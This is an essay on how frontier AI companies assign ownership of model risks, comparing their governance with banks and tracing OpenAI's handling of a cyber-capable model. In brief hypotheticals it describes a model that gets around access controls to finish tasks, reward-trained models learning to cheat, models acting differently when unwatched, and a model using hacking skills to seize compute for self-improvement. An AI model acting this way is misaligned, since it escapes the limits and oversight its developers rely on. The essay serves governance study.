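| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer, for carrying out the policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | None in the decision procedure or governance measures |
| OpenAI | "Leadership", for accepting residual risk | Leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | Since August, research teams share a duty to pause activity that triggers a serious alert |
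| xAI | "Risk owners", whose posts it does not identify | Not stated | None |

Anthropic comes closest to naming a person, but the Responsible Scaling Officer's stated responsibility is to implement the policy, which isn't the same as owning a model's risks. The equivalent in a bank would be an executive responsible for making sure that everyone followed the lending manual, while someone else would still have to answer for the loans.

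The officer also does not clearly belong to one line, as Stelling and colleagues noted about an earlier version of the policy. The officer does first-line work by approving decisions to develop or deploy models, and second-line work by checking major contracts against the policy and receiving reports that staff have broken it. To guard against conflicts of interest, Anthropic lets staff report breaches to at least one executive who does not work for the officer, and reports about the officer's own conduct can go to a member of the board.

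The chief executive and the officer jointly decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. Schuett advised against this kind of split, and the procedure has no rule for disagreements between them. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, after deciding. But both bodies must approve the risk report beforehand if a major part of the case for going ahead is that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

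At Anthropic, subject experts write the risk assessment, and colleagues criticise it before it reaches the two decision-makers. The company shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, so many people could notice a mistake. But the research lead who trained the model has no stated duty at any stage.

OpenAI's leadership "is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", according to a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote. Leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. These rules establish who has power over a release, but not which member of the leadership would be accountable if a model helped criminals attack a hospital's computers.

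The section on allocation of responsibility in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names only companies and a board. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. A regulator needs to know which legal entity to fine, but the section doesn't identify the people who would inspect a training run or whose careers would suffer if they managed its risks badly.

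The same document lists the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. Such posts can change faster than the documents that name them. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's head of safety was leaving and OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice president. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team that month, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). One executive in charge of both research and safety would at least be an obvious candidate for risk owner, but nobody below that executive would be independent of the people training the models.

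xAI is the only one of the three to use the term "risk owners". It writes that it will "integrate the approach of designating risk owners", who will reduce identified risks and watch for critical incidents. This puts the duty to manage a risk on somebody in particular, which the other two companies do less clearly. But xAI does not identify the owners' posts or which risks they own, so an outsider could not tell whether they run the training teams or work in compliance. The commitment also appears under incident reporting instead of governance.

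xAI's governance section is only two sentences long, and both closely match sentences that OpenAI had published a month earlier. They commit the company to internal governance practices that meet the law, and to legal and compliance reviews. Text that fits two competing companies equally well is unlikely to describe how either one divides up its work. xAI also promises to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but does not identify who makes that judgement.

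Other companies' frameworks, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, vary widely. Microsoft delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives. At Amazon, the team that tests for dangerous capabilities reports any model that crosses a threshold to the senior vice president for the model development team, among others, so the head of the first line is at least informed. Nvidia describes building risk awareness into the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers. Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific, since version 2.0 named three councils that might review decisions and version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function".

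In these documents, accountability mainly means checking that the company follows its policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares what such policies share, uses "accountability" to mean internal and external oversight intended to encourage a company to carry out its policy. This oversight is useful, but the second and third lines and the board do most of it. A company could have all of it without telling any research lead that she owns the risks of her model.

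### How outside raters score risk ownership

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. They did this for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, and updated the work in March 2026. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Microsoft scored highest on the risk ownership criterion, at 75%, because it was the only company that explicitly designated risk owners. Anthropic and Nvidia scored 50% because they described relevant roles but did not make ownership formal, and xAI scored 25%. Eight of the 12 companies scored 25% or less, including six that scored 10% or less.

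The companies did much better at explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Nine of the 12 scored at least 50% on that criterion, and six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, scored 75%. So a typical framework sets out what has to happen before a release without identifying who owns the risk.

Scores for the second and third lines were also low. Only Anthropic had anything close to an executive risk officer, and nine companies scored zero. No company had a central function coordinating all its work on AI risk, and at least seven scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company copying its peers' best practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, against a median of 20%. They suggest companies could close much of this gap by adopting arrangements that banks, airlines and nuclear plants have used for years.

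The low ownership scores probably describe the documents fairly, but they are limited evidence about the companies. The ratings cover published commitments, and a company may have assigned its risks clearly in private. They also predate the OpenAI and xAI documents of May and June 2026 and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent, such as OpenAI's governance score, which is 35% in one place and 39% in another.

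A company can also score highly on governance without giving any duty to the people who train its models. The Emirati company G42 scored 90% for its management risk committee, which consists of its Chief Responsible AI Officer, Head of Responsible AI, Head of Technology Risk and General Counsel. All four sound like second-line posts. At Cohere, the chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist, which is close to what Schuett recommended for the first line. The raters counted this as a partial substitute for a risk officer and gave it 25%. Cohere's governance score was the lowest of all, at 7%, but its framework also lacked many other things.

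The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a broader set of grades twice a year. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with a C+ and xAI was one of three companies to fail. The index has six categories, including governance and accountability, but none specifically for risk ownership. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers evidently gave little or no weight to its promise to designate risk owners.

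### One dangerous finding, from test to release

In August 2026 OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, a model it was still developing, might be extremely good at breaking into computer systems. Readers can use the company's published process and its announcements that month to follow the finding from the first tests to release, and to see where nobody in particular owned the risk.

1. **Testing.** Before deployment, every model covered by the *Preparedness Framework* goes through automated tests, and the results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group. In its instructions for this step, OpenAI does not identify the team that writes the report. Nor does it require the lead of the project that produced the model to contribute.
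2. **Judging the danger.** The advisory group decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out the highest level, "Critical". The announcement attributes this conclusion only to "we".
3. **Containing the model.** OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It did not identify who ordered the pause or who would answer for work that carried on when it should have stopped.
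4. **Restarting training.** OpenAI had also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It restarted the run on 28 August, after introducing new safety requirements. The person who judged that the run met them is unstated.
5. **Accepting the remaining risk.** On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Under the framework, the advisory group assesses the safeguards and leadership makes the decision. OpenAI did not name the leader who accepted the residual risk.
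6. **Release.** OpenAI released the model on 3 September, as it announced in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI responded to the finding by delaying parts of Astra's development and release, and it tested the model's protections before letting the public use it. A bank's press announcement wouldn't normally name the responsible executive either, but a British bank would already have sent its regulators that executive's statement of responsibilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public document for regulators, names no individual or post in its section on allocating responsibility.

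The research teams do have one clear duty. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a new system for monitoring models during training and testing. If the system detects that a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

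This gives people in the first line a specific job and a deadline, which is more than most frameworks offer. But it gives the same job to three teams. Like one of Darley and Latané's bystanders, a researcher who knows that security staff have received the same alert might wait for them to act. She may also lose the most from stopping the run. However, three teams are less likely than one to miss an alert altogether. OpenAI could keep that advantage by paging all three and making one named person on duty responsible for the pause, or by having the system stop the activity automatically after 30 minutes.

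OpenAI could make such changes when it revises its *Preparedness Framework*. When it wrote the current version, it expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, when Astra was already suspected of having reached that level, OpenAI was still promising a revision that would bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. The revision could name an executive who owns the cyber risks of each model from the first training run onwards, and require the research lead to report the risks she has found before the Safety Advisory Group sees them.

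## Separate safety teams or safety as everyone's job in AI companies

A research lead with no written duty for her model's risks may assume that the company's safety staff are dealing with them. Those staff often belong to a central safety team, separate from the teams that build and train the models. Researchers may leave safety to this team even if it lacks the authority, information or time to make the models safe.

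Suppose the research lead is training a model that is good at breaking into computer systems. Partway through, she notices that it sometimes gets around access controls to finish a task. She makes a note and carries on, because the safety team will test the model before release. The team receives the finished model ten days before launch, runs its usual tests and never sees her note.

The safety team was weak, and she did not investigate the behaviour herself. The company might have survived either failure alone, since a thorough team could have found the behaviour without her help, and the team's weakness would have mattered less if she had investigated.

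### What former staff have complained about

People who have left AI companies talk mostly about weak safety teams. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. He had worked on the Superalignment team, which researched how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (Obsolete newsletter, 2025), OpenAI reportedly never gave that team the computing power it had promised.

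David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, after three and a half years in which he led the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI rushed from launch to launch with too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that he wants the leading companies to work as rigorously as a nuclear plant, and that OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the culture itself was broken, and he does not think the problem is a missing rule.

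OpenAI's management has acknowledged some of the time pressure. In a July 2026 memo, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that demands on safety were increasing and that "release cycles have come down greatly" (quoted in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter commentary). Information can also fail to reach the people who need it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that one team had seen warning signs in May that the leaders of the company's response to a July security incident did not know about. In it, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

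None of this shows that researchers took less care because a safety team existed. Leike and Robinson blamed the company's priorities, which would hurry both researchers and safety staff. They also ran safety work, so they were well placed to see when colleagues overruled or rushed it. They were less able to see how carefully a research lead checked her model before passing it on.

### Musk's argument for having no safety department

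Elon Musk defended the opposite arrangement in February 2026. Nolan's *X-odus* (2026) reports that his company xAI had just lost two co-founders and at least six other researchers within a few weeks. One of the co-founders, Jimmy Ba, had led both research and safety. Musk reorganised the company into four areas: the Grok chatbot and its voice product, coding, video, and a software business run by AI agents. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) lists no separate area for safety.

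Former employees said Musk had dismantled the safety department. He replied that safety was everyone's job, according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). He added that a separate department would be a powerless fake meant to reassure outsiders, and that Tesla and SpaceX managed without one.

He has a point about powerless departments. The British parliamentary commission thought that three lines of defence had given banks a false sense of security, and a safety team that can't delay anything could do the same for an AI company. In July 2025, xAI released a major model with no safety reports (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*), and whatever safety staff it had did not prevent this.

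A stronger argument for spreading the work is that researchers make many of the decisions that determine how safe a model is. They choose its training data and which behaviour to reward. If they reward a model for finishing tasks and never check how it finished them, it may learn to cheat. A safety team that first sees the model shortly before launch can add filters or ask for a delay, but the research lead could have changed the reward months earlier. If there is no safety team, she also has nobody to leave the problem to.

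Chen gave a milder version of this argument when OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026, though unlike Musk he kept the specialists. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026).

Musk's comparison with cars and rockets is weak. American regulators can order Tesla to recall unsafe cars, and SpaceX needs a government licence to launch. SpaceX has also had a vice president for build and flight reliability, whose job seems similar to a second-line role. When a rocket explodes, SpaceX loses the rocket, which gives its engineers a reason to be careful, whereas an AI developer may lose much less when criminals use its model to attack somebody else.

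Bloomberg reported that Musk also told staff "what matters is velocity and acceleration" at the meeting where he announced the new structure. An engineer who hears this will understand that speed comes first when a safety check would delay a release. The Australian bank ANZ told its employees that risk was everyone's business, and in some instances nobody was accountable for it.

One former xAI employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". The same person said that Musk wanted a less restricted model and regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The source is anonymous and may have left on bad terms. If the account is right, xAI's problem was that Musk did not want some of the safeguards and could overrule or dissolve any department that did, rather than that researchers had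 handed safety to someone else. In June, xAI promised to designate risk owners, which is a partial retreat from Musk's position because it would make particular people responsible for risks.

### The argument for a team that can stop a release

Supporters of a separate safety team can point to the research lead's incentives. She has spent months on the model, her colleagues are waiting for it, and a competitor may release something similar next week. Even if she is honest, she will find it easier to believe a good test result than a bad one. Someone whose career does not depend on the launch is more likely to ask why the model got around the access controls.

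She may also lack the skills. Judging whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus requires people who know how viruses are made. Checking whether a model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching requires methods that many good engineers have never used. A company that spreads this work over 20 teams would need 20 sets of experts or have to accept amateurs on most of the teams. Some of the work also doesn't belong to any one product. When Norman Mu left xAI, where he had led a safety team, he listed the company's first risk management framework and first model cards (public descriptions of a model and its risks) among the team's achievements. A group building a video generator would have had little reason to write either.

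To be independent, a separate safety team needs to see results during training as well as the finished model. It needs its own share of computing power, because testing a large model uses the same chips that researchers want for their next experiment. Its leader must be able to delay a release without risking her job. Banks following the Basel guidelines protect their chief risk officer by requiring the board to approve a dismissal.

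OpenAI's safety teams currently have less independence than that. They report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, who reports to Chen. A head of safety who wants to delay a model must therefore first persuade two people who are also responsible for research. The company's board can reverse a release decision, but only if someone tells it about the disagreement.

Giving the safety team more authority also gives the research lead a better excuse if the model later does harm, as with a bank's risk department. A company could reduce the problem by making her submit her own risk assessment before the safety team starts its tests, and by keeping her accountable for anything she knew and left out of it.

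### When researchers would do better alone

Musk and his critics disagree partly about how careful researchers would be without a safety team. The numerical model of the head of lending can show how much this matters if a research lead takes her place. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous flaw arises 20% of the time if the research lead takes no care, and that the safety team catches half of all flaws.

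| Flaws the research lead would prevent if she worked alone | Residual risk with no safety team | Residual risk with the team |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 9% |
| 60% | 8% | 7% |
| 80% | 4% | 6% |

These figures assume she takes more care when the team disappears. Even so, a team that catches only half of the flaws makes the company safer unless she would prevent more than two thirds of them alone. Musk's position therefore holds only if engineers are both very careful and skilled enough to recognise the danger. Robinson's description of a sprint between launches suggests that OpenAI's researchers seldom have time for that much care, and xAI's staff were hearing about velocity.

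In the model, a company that trains its researchers well and rewards them for caution moves down the table, where a mediocre safety team is harder to justify. Supporters of safety teams would therefore need the team to improve along with the researchers.

### Five reorganisations at OpenAI

OpenAI has had both kinds of arrangement, and has moved its safety staff around often.

| Date | Team | Its task | What happened |
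|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Find out how to build smarter-than-human AI safely | OpenAI disbanded it |
| October 2024 | AGI readiness | Prepare for AI that outperforms people at most valuable work | OpenAI disbanded it as its leader resigned |
| Early 2026 | Mission alignment | Promote the company's mission to benefit humanity | Its seven members moved to other teams |
| July 2026 | Safety teams | Make models safer and test them | They began reporting to an executive who also runs research |
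| July 2026 | Preparedness | Assess catastrophic risks and design ways to contain them | Leaders for separate subjects took charge; OpenAI denies disbanding the team |

These changes differ in importance. Obsolete's *End of an Era* recounts that Miles Brundage, who led the work on AGI readiness, thought neither OpenAI nor the world was ready for AGI. His departure therefore removed an internal critic. The mission alignment team existed to promote the company's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Losing it probably had little effect on model testing, and critics who count it as another lost safety team are using the term too loosely.

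In the dispute about the preparedness team, both sides agree that senior staff now lead the work on separate subjects. OpenAI told Constantin that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. This could make ownership clearer, because a researcher worried about a virus now knows whom to call. But Constantin points out that no single team oversees all these risks any more. A model that used its hacking skills to get more computing power for improving itself would fall under two leaders, and Jain would have to notice that neither was handling the whole problem.

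The July merger also mixed two kinds of safety work. Johannes Heidecke, the departing head of safety systems, had been in charge of aligning models, designing rules for rewarding them, and evaluating them for dangerous capabilities, according to Stan. Alignment and reward rules change how a model behaves, so this is first-line work. Evaluators judge the result, which is second-line work. Chen's argument for bringing safety closer to model development is convincing for the people who shape the model, but much less so for the people who test it. OpenAI could have moved the first group into research and left the evaluators outside.

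Stan notes that the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists several senior departures within about a month: Heidecke, the head of ethics, the former head of mission alignment and a former leader of safety teams. The head of ethics had been in the job for less than a year. One of Axios's sources described the wider executive departures as an overdue clearing of underperforming leaders, so the exits don't prove that OpenAI was pushing safety aside. But because of them, a research lead who wanted to raise a concern in August might have had to find out who now dealt with it.

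### Interviews with engineers and ethics staff

Researchers had described several of these problems before the recent reorganisations. *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (Widder and Nafus, 2023) is the closest study to the worry about hand-offs. It is based on interviews with 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. Guidelines for responsible AI include questions for engineers about how their systems might do harm. The engineers interviewed often thought these questions were beyond their power or skill to answer, or were not their responsibility.

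Widder and Nafus traced this to the way engineers build software from modules that many different people make and adapt. An engineer who adapts an existing model can assume that its makers dealt with the risks, while its makers can assume that whoever turns it into a product will deal with them. Some of the remaining work went to low-status staff. These findings are good evidence that engineers see safety as someone else's job, but that person was often another engineer or a customer, so a company could abolish its safety team and still have the problem.

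Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations on four continents for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. The interviewees commonly faced a lack of accountability and badly aligned incentives, in organisations that acted mainly under outside pressure. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into technology products. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and their work was hard to express in the metrics that companies reward. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on, and people who raised a problem took a personal risk.

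Robinson's complaint about launches in 2026 closely resembles what those 25 people described three years earlier. The agreement is useful because their jobs differed, with most of the earlier interviewees concerned with matters such as fairness, while Robinson wrote about frontier models. But Robinson and the interviewees were all specialists describing how others treated their work. Interviews with those others would be more informative. A researcher could ask people who train frontier models to describe the last risk they noticed, what they did about it, and whom they expected to deal with it.

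The newer evidence consists mainly of statements by former employees and companies' explanations of their own reorganisations. It is enough to show that safety staff have often been short of time and standing. It is still unknown whether a model's builders become more careful when a company closes its safety team. xAI might have provided a test in February 2026, but it lost many researchers and changed its priorities at the same time. Its fall in the Future of Life Institute's safety index that summer is also poor evidence, because a company's position depends partly on what its rivals do.

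### Specialists inside research teams

A company can combine the two arrangements by placing safety specialists in the teams that train models. A specialist who sat near the research lead might hear about the problem with the access controls on the day she noticed it. The research lead could also learn from the specialist which behaviours deserve a closer look, making it easier for her to be careful.

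Banks have tried this, with mixed results. At the investment bank where Zhivitskaya worked, central risk staff were supposed to spend time on the trading floor every week but often did not. At Credit Suisse, traders relied entirely on a control team inside the business, and the bank put a former salesman in charge of it. An AI company could reduce these dangers by letting the head of safety, rather than the research lead, decide the specialist's pay and promotion. It could also move specialists to a new team every year or so, before they become too attached to one model, though it would lose some of their knowledge of that model.

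Companies can also include safety in researchers' performance reviews. It is better to measure the share of known flaws that a researcher reported before anyone else found them than to count the flaws in her model, because a count would encourage her to hide them. Suppose the research lead reported eight of the ten serious flaws in her model, and a colleague reported none of the three in his. He would do better on a simple count, although she has been more open and probably more careful. The company would still have to consider why her model had so many flaws, and to ignore trivial ones so that researchers don't pad their reports.

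Reviews of this kind give the research lead a reason to look for risks, and the specialist helps her recognise them. Neither replaces an independent test before release, because both depend on people who want the model to succeed.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

The experience of banks is a fair guide to incentives in AI companies, though the two kinds of company are quite different in other respects. Bankers earned bonuses for sales while risk officers lacked the status to challenge them, and Leike and Robinson describe a similar imbalance between products and safety.

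A bank's head of lending usually understands her risks at least as well as the risk department does, because she knows her customers and everyone knows what a default is. A research lead at an AI company may have built a model with dangerous abilities that nobody has discovered yet, and researchers are still developing the methods for finding them. The research lead can own the risk in the sense of answering for it, but may be unable to assess it alone. Specialists are therefore more important than in consumer lending, and the research lead has a better excuse for relying on them.

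Banks also suffer directly from many of their own mistakes, because bad loans reduce the lender's profits even if taxpayers pay for the worst disasters. However, if an AI model helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer most, and the developer may face nothing worse than a lawsuit and bad publicity. In the numerical model, this means a smaller penalty for carelessness, so researchers would take less care without a safety team, and even a mediocre team would be worth having.

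A lender can also learn from repetition because it makes thousands of loans. If its checks miss one forged tax record in ten, it can absorb the losses and improve the checks. A leading AI company trains far fewer models, and a single missed flaw could be catastrophic. Catching 90% of flaws would be excellent in a lending department, but hardly reassuring for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Leading AI companies therefore have more reason than lenders to want both careful researchers and a strong independent check, even where the two overlap.

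Nobody has established whether a risk department makes managers careless, even though supervisors have been inspecting banks for decades. The Basel Committee has questioned 60 large banks about the same principles, and the Australian regulator has compared 36 institutions. Comparing AI companies is unlikely to show soon whether a separate safety team has that effect, because there are only a handful of leading developers and OpenAI alone has reorganised its safety work several times since 2024.

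AI companies have one advantage over banks in that their researchers leave detailed records of their work in code, training logs and messages. When a safety team finds a flaw, the company could check whether signs of it appeared during training, who saw them, and whether that person told anyone. It could also adapt the experiment on loan officers by choosing at random which projects get a full safety review, limiting the experiment to models too weak to be dangerous. If researchers who expected the full review reported fewer of the signs of flaws that appeared in their logs, that would be direct evidence that they were leaving safety to the safety team.
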